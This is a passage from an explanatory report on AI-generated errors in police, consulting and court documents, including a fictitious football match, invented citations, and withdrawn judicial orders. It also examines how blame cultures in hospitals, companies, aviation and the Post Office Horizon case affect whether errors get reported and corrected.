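Cooke attributed only the West Ham match to AI, but the committee later saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam had also come from a Copilot query. It also concluded that an AI search had supplied some of the questionable material in the letter of 10 October. Copilot was therefore the source of more than one of the eight errors, but the published evidence doesn't show exactly how many. At least one of the others came from a person. Guildford told the committee that the figure of 5,000 officers was a "professional assumption".

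The West Ham match probably mattered least, though it attracted the most attention. The sentence about it accuses no one, and naming a real match instead would have left the case for a ban just as strong. The claims about Amsterdam mattered most because, according to the committee, the force's assessment of those events was the "tipping point" that led it to recommend a ban.

The written report could only have affected the panel's decision to keep the ban, because the panel had chosen the ban on 16 October, eight days before it received the report. Cooke reviewed recordings of the police briefings on 7 and 16 October and found none of these inaccuracies except a discrepancy over the number of flags burned. But he thought the false claims were in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban. The panel's chair had also received some of the claims in the letter of 10 October.

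The police also had real reasons for concern, including what they considered reliable intelligence that some local people intended to "arm themselves" against the visiting fans. Both Cooke and the committee accepted that the match was high-risk, and neither found evidence that antisemitism had motivated the recommendation. A ban might have been defensible on accurate evidence, but the force would have had to explain that much of the danger was to Maccabi's supporters, whereas its public statements concentrated on the danger they posed.

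### Confirmation bias

Cooke concluded that *confirmation bias* had influenced the force's assessment, and the committee agreed. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, accept and remember information that supports what one already believes. It lets errors through because people check a claim less carefully when it fits their view.

The table gives some support for this, because all seven claims about Amsterdam made the disorder look worse or the Maccabi fans more dangerous. Careless officers would probably have made some mistakes in the other direction too. However, Cooke listed only some of the inaccuracies, and several may share a source, so this isn't a fair sample. The material the force already had is stronger evidence. Cooke was told that officers had assessed the official Dutch reports, which contained the true accounts of the canal and the injured officer, yet the force's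 report included the false ones.

The order of events made this worse. The panel asked for a clearer rationale after the police had stated their preference, and for a full written report after it had decided on the ban. Someone who has to justify a decision already made will look for evidence that supports it. The committee found that the police had chosen evidence selectively to justify the ban, and that the panel's requests let them "further harden" their case.

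The force also heard from few people who disagreed. It consulted the Community Security Trust, a national charity that works on the safety of British Jews, but it didn't consult Birmingham's Jewish community until after it had recommended the ban. A representative of the trust had warned that he did not speak for local people. The committee thought earlier conversations might have given the police a different view of Maccabi's fans.

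Confirmation bias is a poor explanation of how the West Ham match got in, though. The intelligence manager ran the search on 5 September, nearly a month before the force turned against admitting the fans, so there was not yet a case for a ban to confirm. Automation bias may explain the first step, if the manager trusted Copilot's answer despite finding nothing elsewhere. After that, people probably accepted the match because it was a dull background detail that nobody had a reason to doubt. By October, confirmation bias may have removed any remaining inclination to check.

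AI tools can also reinforce the bias. A person who asks a chatbot for examples of violence by a club's supporters will tend to get them, and if few incidents are on record, some may be exaggerated or made up. Nobody has published the wording of the police queries, so it's unclear whether this happened in Birmingham.

### Blame and repairs

Guildford retired with immediate effect on 16 January. The elected police and crime commissioner, Simon Foster, first said that Guildford had acted with honour, but three days later referred him to the police complaints body, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), according to The Independent's *Retired chief constable referred to watchdog over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*. IOPC (2026) announced its own investigation the same day.

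On 26 August 2026 the IOPC named Guildford and described three other officers and a member of staff whose conduct it was also investigating. Its *Letter from the Independent Office for Police Conduct relating to its investigation*, addressed to the Home Affairs Committee, has the same date. The staff member, a senior officer and Guildford may have committed gross misconduct, the more serious category, and the other two officers may have committed misconduct. The IOPC alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and later did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It also alleges that Guildford failed to make sure that the report was properly scrutinised. The IOPC stressed that disciplinary proceedings won't necessarily follow.

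The investigation therefore extends well beyond the person who typed the query. Under a just culture, that person's treatment would depend on what they knew. Somebody who believed Copilot's answer and passed it on made an honest mistake, even if using the tool broke a rule. If they later realised it was wrong and stayed silent, that would be concealment. The IOPC did not say in its announcement which of these it suspects.

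The force's most visible correction was to stop using Copilot. The acting chief constable, Scott Green, suspended it "until further notice" and promised training across the force, The Jewish Chronicle reported. The suspension was still in place on 5 March, according to Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026). The committee recommended that the force promote transparency and attention to detail. Green told an oversight meeting that the force would add the committee's recommendations to its action plan, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Accountability and Governance Board Agenda* (2026).

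Suspending Copilot makes sense while a force works out how far the problem extends, but a further ban adds little because nobody had authorised this use of it. A ban also wouldn't have prevented the confusion over 5,000 officers or the merging of sources about the Israeli military. In Parallel Parliament's *Craig Guildford* (2026), the policing minister, Sarah Jones, said that officers should thoroughly "sense check" AI output before using it. The West Ham match would pass that test, because an English club could easily have played an Israeli one in a European competition, so officers would have had to check whether the match took place.

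### Deloitte's report on welfare penalties

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review by the consulting firm Deloitte that cost about A$440,000. Deloitte had examined the partly automated system that penalises jobseekers who fail to meet the conditions of their benefits.

Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who works on health and welfare law, found that the report cited publications that didn't exist. According to the Associated Press, he became suspicious when he saw a book attributed to a colleague, the constitutional lawyer Lisa Burton Crawford, because he had never heard of it and its subject was outside her field. He found about 20 errors, including an invented quotation from a judge. He alerted the media, and the Australian Financial Review reported the problem in August.

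As with the false match, a quick search could have caught these references. Rudge noticed because he knew what Crawford had written. A civil servant reading the same footnote would have seen a real professor at a real university. A list of well over a hundred references also discourages readers from checking each one.

The department put a corrected version online in early October. Deloitte had replaced or removed the false references and rewritten its summary of a court case. It also disclosed that its team had used tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which ran on the department's own cloud account. It had not disclosed this in July. Deloitte did not say that the model had produced the false references. It agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee.

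Both Deloitte and the department maintained that the corrections didn't change the report's findings or recommendations. Rudge pointed out to the Guardian that in some places Deloitte had replaced one false reference with several real ones. This suggested to him that the original statement hadn't been based on any particular source, and that the authors had looked for support afterwards. He was still reluctant to dismiss the whole report, because its conclusions agreed with other evidence.

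Both sides could be right. A statement can be true even if its reference is false, and anything Deloitte learned by examining the computer system itself wouldn't depend on the academic literature. The report's statements about the law are more open to doubt. To settle the question, somebody would have to check whether each sentence that carried a false reference holds without one, and which recommendations rely on that sentence. Deloitte and the department that commissioned the report both gave assurances that nothing had changed, and both had an interest in saying so. The refund doesn't establish whether readers could rely on the report.

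### What a full correction involves

Deleting a false sentence corrects the document, but it doesn't correct other copies or the conclusions and decisions that people based on the sentence. A full correction takes four more tasks.

Somebody has to trace every use of a false claim. Guildford's letter of 15 January traced the West Ham match fairly well, from the email to the plan, the meeting and the report. But the report had other uses. An officer told Cooke that the force had drawn its main media messages from it, and someone had leaked it to the press. Tracing one known error forward will also miss other errors from the same source. Guildford's account left out Copilot's false statements about Amsterdam, and checking what else people had taken from the tool might have uncovered them in January. Similarly, a reviewer who finds one invented book in Deloitte's report should check all the references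 and then the quotations.

The conclusions then need retesting without the false material. In Birmingham this would have meant removing the eight claims and asking whether the remaining evidence still justified a ban, or whether the police could have kept the away fans apart from everyone else, as they do at other high-risk matches. The errors became public only after the match. Retesting is also open to confirmation bias, because people tend to uphold conclusions they reached themselves. It is better done by someone who had no part in the original work and who, ideally, sees the corrected evidence before the old conclusion.

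The people who acted on the false claim should hear directly that it was false. In the police case, they included the advisory group, the two clubs, the ministers who had answered questions about the ban and the supporters who had missed the match. A corrected file on a website reaches only those who go back to it, and a researcher who downloaded Deloitte's report in July and cited it in September would have no reason to do so. Authors can't find every reader, but they usually know whom they sent the document to and who used it to make a decision.

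Finally, the organisation has to say how the error arose, so that readers can judge what else to doubt. If someone mistyped a date, readers have reason to doubt only that date, but if an AI tool invented a match, they have reason to doubt everything that came from the tool. Deloitte disclosed that its team had used AI, but readers had to guess whether the AI had caused the false references.

An explanation of how an error happened is a factual claim, so it needs a source. Guildford gave MPs two wrong explanations, and both needed correcting. On 1 December he could have said that the match was fictitious, that the force didn't yet know where it had come from, and that he would ask the people who had done the research. That would have been briefly embarrassing, but he would have had nothing to retract in January.

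## Invented citations in United States courts

Courts expose AI errors better than most workplaces do. In a lawsuit, somebody usually stands to gain by checking citations, because a lawyer who shows that the other side cited a false source weakens its argument and its standing with the judge. Nobody who received the Birmingham police report had a similar incentive to look up the West Ham match. Anyone with access to a legal database can also find out in a minute or two whether a cited decision exists, because the citation gives a volume and page number. Most filings are public, so reporters and academics can check them too, and judges who find an error often describe it in a written ruling.

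### Two withdrawn orders

On 23 July 2025 two federal judges with unrelated cases each withdrew an order that contained false statements.

On 30 June, Julien Neals, a district judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a securities lawsuit involving the biopharmaceutical company CorMedix. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, his opinion misquoted the defendants, attributed quotations to earlier decisions that did not contain them, and said other courts had denied motions to dismiss that they had in fact granted. The defendants' lawyers wrote to him about the errors on 22 July.

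In a letter that the committee later published, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research on the case without permission and without telling anyone. Neals did not allow generative AI for research or drafting in his chambers (a judge's office and staff), but he had only passed on the rule by word of mouth. The law school prohibited it as well. Draft opinions normally went through several levels of review, including a software check of the citations. This early draft reached the docket, the court's public file on the case, without that review.

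On 20 July, Henry Wingate, a district judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order that stopped the state from enforcing a law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* that the order named as plaintiffs 11 people and organisations that had never joined the case. It also quoted four phrases that are not in the law and cited declarations by four people who do not appear in the record. The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. Wingate (2025) explained in his own letter that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to summarise public information from the docket. Here too, an early draft had gone onto the docket without the usual review.

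In both cases the losing side found the errors. The winning side in Mississippi could just as easily have noticed that 11 of the listed plaintiffs were not part of its case, but it had less reason to complain. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use* reproduces a speech by the committee's chair, Senator Chuck Grassley. The parties in these cases could afford good lawyers, and he feared that the truth might never have come out if the errors had hurt a poor person or someone without a lawyer.

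Neither judge mentioned AI at first. Neals disclosed in a footnote to his replacement opinion that the court had inadvertently issued a preliminary draft. Wingate called the errors clerical and wrote on 1 August that "No further explanation is warranted", according to the ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*. Both judges disclosed the use of AI in October, three months after withdrawing the orders, when Grassley asked them directly. Wingate added that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm certain information, not an error in legal reasoning.

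Both judges blamed the missing review, but neither explained who had put the draft on the docket or how, although that is the step they most needed to fix. Their letters, written a day apart, share several sentences almost word for word, so it's hard to tell how alike the two failures were.

A skipped review doesn't easily explain what happened next in Mississippi. After the state complained, Wingate's chambers posted a corrected order that still cited a 1974 appeal decision called *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. Vance and Bose (2025) reported in *AI ruling?* on 28 July that they had searched for the case and that either it did not exist or the citation was wrong. In August Wingate issued a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order that incorporated the corrected one. He did not mention *Cousins* in his October letter.

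The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which hears appeals from Mississippi, learned at a hearing in 2026 that *Cousins* does not exist. On 22 October 2026, the court set aside the injunction and moved the case to another judge. Two reporters had questioned the citation within five days, but the courts took 15 months to deal with it. The reporters had no power to correct the order, and Wingate, who did, had not answered their questions about it.

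AI was only one of the reasons for moving the case. Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), a partisan blog post, quotes the ruling at length, including passages where the appeals court also accused Wingate of getting the law wrong. One of the three judges joined only the final paragraph, which contained the outcome. Legal Tech Monitor (2026) reported that Judge Jerry Smith asked at the hearing whether anyone could be confident that the invented names and statements had not affected Wingate's reasoning. Wingate had in effect vouched for his own reasoning when he called the errors clerical, much as Deloitte and its client vouched for their own report.

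Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft independently before he sees it. His staff must also print every cited case from Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and attach the printouts to the final draft. The printing rule looks especially useful because nobody can print a case that doesn't exist. The printout for *Cousins* would have been missing, and a draft with no cases attached is visibly unfinished. But a printout exposes a false quotation only if somebody reads it, and the rule would not have caught the invented plaintiffs, whose names the clerk needed to compare with the court's own file.

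Neals put his ban on generative AI in writing and strengthened his review process. The written ban removes any excuse for not knowing the rule, but the intern had already broken both the verbal ban and a school's strict policy. It may also be hard to decide what the ban covers. Neals noted that common research tools, including his chambers' own citation checker, now have AI features that users can't avoid. His clerks therefore have to verify the checker's work.

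### Whether a flawed order should stay public

Both judges said they removed the flawed orders from public view because someone might cite them in a later case, particularly a person without a lawyer who didn't know that the court had withdrawn them. An order carries a judge's authority, so a reader who finds a copy has little reason to doubt it.

Mississippi asked Wingate to restore the original order to the docket, arguing that the parties and the appeals court needed a complete record, according to News From The States. Wingate refused, but the state had already attached a copy to one of its filings. The appeals court later wrote that it was "lucky" to have that copy, Robinson reports. Without it, the judges deciding whether the invented material had affected Wingate's reasoning would have had to look for the evidence in the clerk's archive. Grassley also asked both judges to restore their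 original orders.

Both judges pointed out that the clerk's office keeps a copy and that the docket shows the removal. A reader can see from this that something changed, but not what. In Mississippi the date was also confusing, because the corrected order was stamped 20 July but its signature was dated 22 July. Clerks in other courts could not have learned from either notice of removal what AI errors look like in a judicial order.

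A court could meet both concerns by leaving the old order in place, marking every page as withdrawn and attaching a list of the corrections. The mark would warn anyone tempted to cite the order. To compile the list, somebody would have to go through the order line by line, which might have turned up *Cousins* in July 2025. Wingate noted that no policy required him to mark a corrected opinion in this way, but such a policy would be easy to adopt.

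### Lawyers' filings

Lawyers had been filing invented citations for at least two years by then. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, a brief written with AI cited seven cases that did not exist, and one of the invented decisions listed a real judge on its panel. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod (2026), the chief judge of the Fifth Circuit, describes *Mata* as the first high-profile incident of its kind in the federal courts. Elrod warns that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations from real cases. These are harder to recognise because a reader who searches for the case will find it and may stop there, just as the analyst at the delivery company could have found "18%" in the review.

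Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of such cases. It had nearly 250 entries in August 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal technology vendor.

An entry usually requires a court or tribunal to have found, or at least implied, that somebody relied on false material from an AI tool. An opponent's accusation is not enough, though Charlotin includes some judicial decisions when the use of AI is alleged but unconfirmed. Most entries involve invented citations, but he also counts other false AI-generated arguments. He leaves out false citations with no apparent link to AI. Because members of the public contribute cases, coverage also depends on who looks for them.

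The database therefore includes only errors that somebody found, a judge chose to discuss and a contributor noticed. An invented citation that neither the opponent nor the judge looks up may help decide a case and never appear in the database.

Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis by the company LawDistrict, which found that 60% of the US cases involved people representing themselves. Of 3,609 errors, 53% were invented citations, 26% misdescribed a real case and 20% were false quotations. These shares partly reflect how easy each kind of error is to find, since a simple search can expose an invented case, while spotting a misdescribed one requires careful reading.

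Specialised legal tools reduce the risk without removing it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that look up documents before answering. Newer versions may do better, but Charlotin's entries for late April 2026 still include cases in which lawyers had used legal tools from LexisNexis and CoCounsel.

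### Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion

Large firms can afford several layers of checking, but every layer can miss the same error. In April 2026 the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion for Prince Global Holdings in a New York bankruptcy court. The case came under Chapter 15 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which deals with foreign insolvencies. The motion contained invented citations and misquoted the Code, according to Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026), drawing on the New York Times, reports three dozen errors, some of which the firm called clerical.

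The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors. Above the Law (2026) reports that Andrew Dietderich, who co-leads Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring practice, learned of them on 16 April and wrote to the judge two days later. By then the motion had been with the court for nine or ten days (reports differ on the filing date).

Dietderich told the judge that the firm had comprehensive policies and training on AI, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. The firm also advises OpenAI on the "safe and ethical deployment" of AI, as Above the Law noted. But the people working on the motion had not followed the firm's AI policies. The firm's standard review then failed to detect the errors before filing, according to Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*.

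The reviewer's check was formally separate from the author's, but it is likely to be weakest when the author's has failed. A reviewer who assumes that the author has verified the citations will probably concentrate on the argument, and an emergency leaves both people less time to check.

The motion included a request for *ex parte* relief, meaning relief granted before the court hears from the other side. The opponent may check such a filing too late to affect the ruling, so a judge who grants the request has to rely more heavily on the lawyer who makes it.

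Sullivan & Cromwell's response was better than many. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) reports that Dietderich attached a schedule of the errors to his letter and that the firm re-reviewed its other filings in the case. It found no other errors that it believed came from AI. A review of one case would not cover filings that the same people had drafted for other clients. Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the firm also told the judge it was considering whether to improve its training and review. More training would help only if the people who drafted the filing had not known the rules, and the firm said its training already covered them.

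### Whether sanctions reduce errors

Judges can fine lawyers, make them pay the other side's costs, order them to take courses, suspend them or refer them to the bar, the body that licenses them. Recorded financial penalties for AI errors have passed $1.15 million in total, according to Legal Reader. In early May 2026, nine of the 18 most recent entries for lawyers in Charlotin's database included a financial penalty, ranging from $1,000 to $17,200 with a median of $2,500. None of the 28 most recent entries for people representing themselves included a financial penalty, and most of those people received a warning.

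The number of cases kept rising as penalties accumulated. Legal Reader counts 574 US cases in the first half of 2026, against 526 in all of 2025. But *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports research that found the number of new cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. This decline may mean that lawyers have learned from other people's fines.

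Neither trend settles the matter, because the number of cases depends on how many people use AI, how careful they are, and how hard others look for errors. Lawyers have taken up AI quickly. Opponents have learned that it is worth looking for false citations, and Charlotin has built an automatic reference checker from his own database. The hypothetical figures below show how cases could multiply even as lawyers became more careful.

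| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings drafted with AI | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Share that contain a false citation | 5% | 2.5% |
| Filings with a false citation | 500 | 1,000 |
| Detection rate | 20% | 40% |
| Cases found | 100 | 400 |

In this example the risk per filing halves and the number of cases found quadruples. A falling count is just as ambiguous. Sanctions may have made lawyers check more, but better AI models would also produce fewer false citations. Judges may have tired of writing about the problem, which would keep cases out of the database. Errors may also have shifted to false quotations, which readers miss more often. Contributors may not yet have added all the recent cases.

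Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves would be more informative. Both groups use the improving models, but lawyers face much heavier penalties and are more likely to hear about penalties given to others. If penalties reduce errors, errors should fall faster among lawyers. The comparison would still be imperfect, because lawyers' better tools and greater training could have the same effect. Measuring the effect of penalties properly would require checking random samples of filings from before and after the penalties rose.

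### What a signature certifies

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law. The rule applies whether the lawyer, a junior colleague or a chatbot wrote the text. The Fifth Circuit considered also requiring people to certify either that they had not used AI or that a human had checked its text. It dropped the proposal after receiving 13 comments, many from people who argued that the existing rules already imposed this duty. Judge Cronan in New York, however, requires lawyers to disclose any use of AI and certify that they personally reviewed the filing. Florida has changed its court rules to require that filings include verification that the cited authorities exist, according to UNC Law Library.

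There is a good case for holding the signer responsible. Somebody must have the final duty to check, and the person who signs can decide how much time to spend checking and refuse to file until it's done. If responsibility stopped with the intern or the tool, everyone above them could assume that someone else had checked. Grassley argued that a judge can't blame a law clerk any more than a lawyer can blame a junior associate, because the judge's and lawyer's own names are on the documents.

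Fairness to others also supports sanctions, even if they deter nobody. An opponent who spends hours searching for a case that doesn't exist has a claim to be reimbursed for that time. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a ruling in which New York judge Linda Kevins pointed out that briefs also harm judges when they attribute invented opinions to them.

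Courts can also punish lawyers for concealing a mistake, separately from making it. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit confronted the lawyer Heather Hersh with 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in a reply brief she had signed. She blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI. When the judges asked her directly, she admitted using it but said it had only helped her organise and tidy the text. They searched the legal websites she named, did not find the quotations and did not believe her. They fined her $2,500 both for failing to verify the brief and for not being forthcoming about it. A just culture would also distinguish concealment from error, though a lawyer who fears any admission may take a different lesson from the case (a later section covers the evidence on punishment and reporting).

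The objection to fines is that they come after the filing and do little to help anyone find the error before it. The court had Hersh's brief for three months before the judges challenged it. She, Sullivan & Cromwell and the lawyers in *Mata* all already had a duty to check their filings. Elrod herself acknowledges that the problem has grown despite news stories, courses and judges' warnings.

Fines are also a weak incentive if most errors escape notice. Suppose courts catch one in five of the filings that contain false citations and fine each lawyer $2,500. The average fine per false filing is then $500. Checking 30 citations at five minutes each takes two and a half hours, or $750 of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. A lawyer who thought only about the fine would skip the check. Public embarrassment and the threat to a licence add a good deal to the deterrent, so few lawyers would reason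 this way. Many of those caught probably never weighed the risk, because they believed the citations were real.

According to The Straits Times, a Louisiana lawyer filed a motion containing false quotations even after a law clerk had found invented ones in his first draft. The lawyer asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to correct them, then filed the new draft without reviewing it or having it checked again. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented, fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course.

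A firm or a court could automate much of this checking with a program that looks up whether a cited case exists and whether a quotation appears in it. Invented citations and false quotations make up 73% of the errors in LawDistrict's figures, so a court that ran such a program when a lawyer uploaded a filing could catch most of the errors before the judge or the opponent read it. The program would raise some false alarms over unpublished decisions and old cases missing from the database, and it would need to run again on every corrected version. The remaining errors misdescribe real cases, and somebody still has to read the decisions to find them.

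## How blame and error tolerance affect reporting

A program can look up legal citations without anyone's help, but most other AI errors become known only if someone who notices them tells a person who can correct them. Whether people report errors depends partly on what they expect to happen when they do. The best evidence on this is about human errors and predates language models.

### Medication errors on hospital wards

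In 1996 Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher who studies teams, published a paper on drug errors in hospitals. It opens with a heart surgery patient who had a bag of lidocaine, which steadies the heartbeat, hanging in place of heparin, which prevents clots. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a detailed summary of the paper, an evening nurse found the bag more than 24 hours after the patient's admission, when at least six professionals had already been responsible for the patient's care. Edmondson wanted to know whether some teams catch such errors better than others, and she expected well-led teams to have fewer errors.

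Edmondson studied eight randomly selected units at two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators working independently of her looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. They counted errors that had harmed a patient or could have, and the rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. She separately surveyed nurses, doctors and pharmacists about their units, and 159 of 289 replied.

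The units with better-rated leaders had more recorded errors. The rank correlation between a unit's error rate and its rating of the nurse manager's coaching was 0.74, where 1 would mean that both measures put the units in the same order. The correlation between error rates and ratings of working relationships was also 0.74.

Edmondson thought that these units had a higher d in F = E × d because their staff were more willing to report errors. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports. For errors that chart review also found, it was 0.31, which could easily be chance in so small a sample. This difference supports her explanation, because if the better-led nurses had simply made more mistakes, the same pattern should have appeared in the charts. Sicker patients don't explain the link either, since it became slightly stronger when Edmondson adjusted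 for how ill the patients were.

A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, observed each unit and ranked all eight by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the ranking by error rate, with one unit out of place. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager made her feel "on trial". Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* reports that nurse managers in more open units often wore scrubs and talked to staff about their own mistakes.

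Edmondson's study covered only eight units. Its direct measure of willingness to report had a correlation of only 0.55 with error rates, which was not statistically significant. She also acknowledged that she could not separate the errors made from the errors detected. Her study is good evidence that recorded errors are a poor way to rank teams, but it can't show that open teams make fewer mistakes.

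Later research on nursing units points the other way. Vogus and Sutcliffe found that units whose nurses discussed mistakes and watched for problems together went on to report *fewer* medication errors and patient falls over the next six months, a finding they built on in *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways*. Both results can be right. If openness doubles the detection rate and cuts errors by 30%, the number of reported errors rises by 40%. If it raises the detection rate by half and cuts errors by half, the number falls by 25%. The drop in patient falls hints at real improvement, because a fall is harder to conceal than a wrong dose.

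Besides fear, being busy and taking pride in coping alone can keep people from reporting errors. Edmondson and her colleague Anita Tucker saw both among nurses at nine hospitals, who dealt with 93% of the problems and errors they met by a quick fix, without telling anyone who could address the cause. People who correct a wrong date in an AI draft without reporting it do much the same. They fix that draft, but the next person to use the tool for that task won't know what to look for.

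### Error culture and company profits

Outside hospitals, van Dyck, Frese and colleagues (2005), in *Organizational Error Management Culture and Its Impact on Performance*, surveyed managers at 65 medium-sized Dutch companies and then at 47 German ones. The managers rated 17 statements, on a scale from 1 to 5, about how far people in their company talk about their errors, help each other when something goes wrong, and find and fix errors quickly. A high score comes close to error tolerance in the useful sense, because it requires correcting errors as well as talking about them.

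Dutch companies with higher error-culture scores came closer to meeting their own goals. They also did better on an independent financial index of their chances of survival, though the index was available for only 25 of the companies. In Germany, companies with higher scores had a higher return on assets (profit relative to invested capital) in 1998, even after adjusting for their 1997 return. A score one standard deviation higher went with a return 0.27 standard deviations higher. Error culture explained 6% of the variation in returns beyond what the 1997 return, company size and sector explained.

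The researchers calculated that a manufacturer could raise its return from 7.7% to 10% by improving its error culture by one standard deviation. This assumes that the culture caused the profits, which is uncertain because managers received the questionnaire in autumn 1998, when their companies had already earned most of that year's profit. A good year may have led them to rate their colleagues more favorably. Ordinary employees, who might have described the culture differently, did not take part. Later field studies have linked similar cultures to innovation and safety, but they don't establish cause either, since good management could produce both the culture and the results.

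In the Dutch survey, van Dyck and colleagues also asked about covering up errors and feeling strain over them. These had no significant relationship with performance, perhaps because the scale mixed two different things. The study therefore gives no direct evidence that fear of errors costs companies money. The benefit, if it is real, was associated with discussing and fixing errors, so a company that only stops punishing people may not gain much.

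Interviews with 16 of the Dutch managers help explain how blame delays discovery. One had shouted at people for their mistakes as a new supervisor, but stopped because they became fearful and less open, and their errors came to light later. At a retail company, workers had to stamp an identification code on their work, and some left it off so that nobody could trace their mistakes. A company that logs AI use mainly to find culprits should expect gaps in the log for the same reason. Only one of the 16 managers said their company had an explicit approach to errors, and that approach focused on preventing them.

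### Confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that this airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), responded by funding a national system for reports of such incidents, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

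Pilots have good reason not to report their mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licences, so the reports go to NASA, which can't penalise them. NASA employs pilots and former air traffic controllers and mechanics to analyse the reports, and doesn't allow them to work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

Anyone involved in aviation can file a report, on paper or online. Two analysts read it within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. If it describes a hazard, such as a misleading chart, they send a warning without names to whoever can fix it. They select some reports for closer analysis and may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, stamped to show when the report arrived, and keeps no copy. NASA adds an anonymised account of each report selected for analysis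 to a public database and destroys the original.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how people who report violations are protected. The FAA won't ask NASA for a report or use one to take action against anybody. If it learns about a violation some other way, it can still investigate and record a finding, but the reporter can avoid a fine or suspension by showing the stamped strip from their report. To qualify, the violation must have been inadvertent, the FAA must not have found the person in violation of the rules in the past five years, and the person must have filed the report within ten days of the violation or of when they became aware of it or should have.

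NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names still attached, and the waiver doesn't cover events that reveal a lack of competence or qualifications. The system is therefore mainly for mistakes that could have led to an accident but didn't.

The ten-day rule would suit AI errors, because people often discover them long after they occur. If the ten days started when the mistake happened, the analyst at the delivery company might have lost her protection before she discovered it. The words "should have been aware" discourage people from deliberately not looking for errors.

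ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports, and usually gets over 10,000 a month. These numbers show that people are willing to use it, but they don't measure how much safer it has made flying, and NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents it has prevented. A drop in reports is also hard to interpret. AIN (2025), an aviation news outlet, described one at a separate programme run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation. The foundation said the possible reasons included better safety and seasonal effects, but warned that fewer employees might be taking part. AIN thought this last explanation could be the most likely, because reports to ASRS had stayed high.

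Removing names, as ASRS does, works well for warning others about a hazard, but an employer also needs somebody to correct the faulty board paper, and that usually reveals who wrote it. The correction should therefore go straight to the person responsible for the document, while the account of how the error happened can go confidentially to someone outside the author's chain of command. In a team of five, removing the name may not be enough to hide anyone's identity.

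The British Post Office, by contrast, blamed users for errors in Horizon, the conventional accounting software behind the wrongful prosecutions mentioned earlier. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran many of its branches, were best placed to detect the errors. When they reported shortfalls that they couldn't explain, the Post Office treated their reports as evidence against them and told them to make up the money. Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal* puts the number wrongly held responsible in the thousands. Because reporting a shortfall meant owing the money, some people signed off accounts that they knew didn't balance, and the Post Office then prosecuted them for it. Wrongful convictions continued from 1999 to 2015, according to The Independent. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) published the first volume of its findings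 in July 2025. Its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, found that senior people had known about bugs in an older version of Horizon but had "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", as the Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025) quotes him.

### Hidden AI use and unclear responsibility

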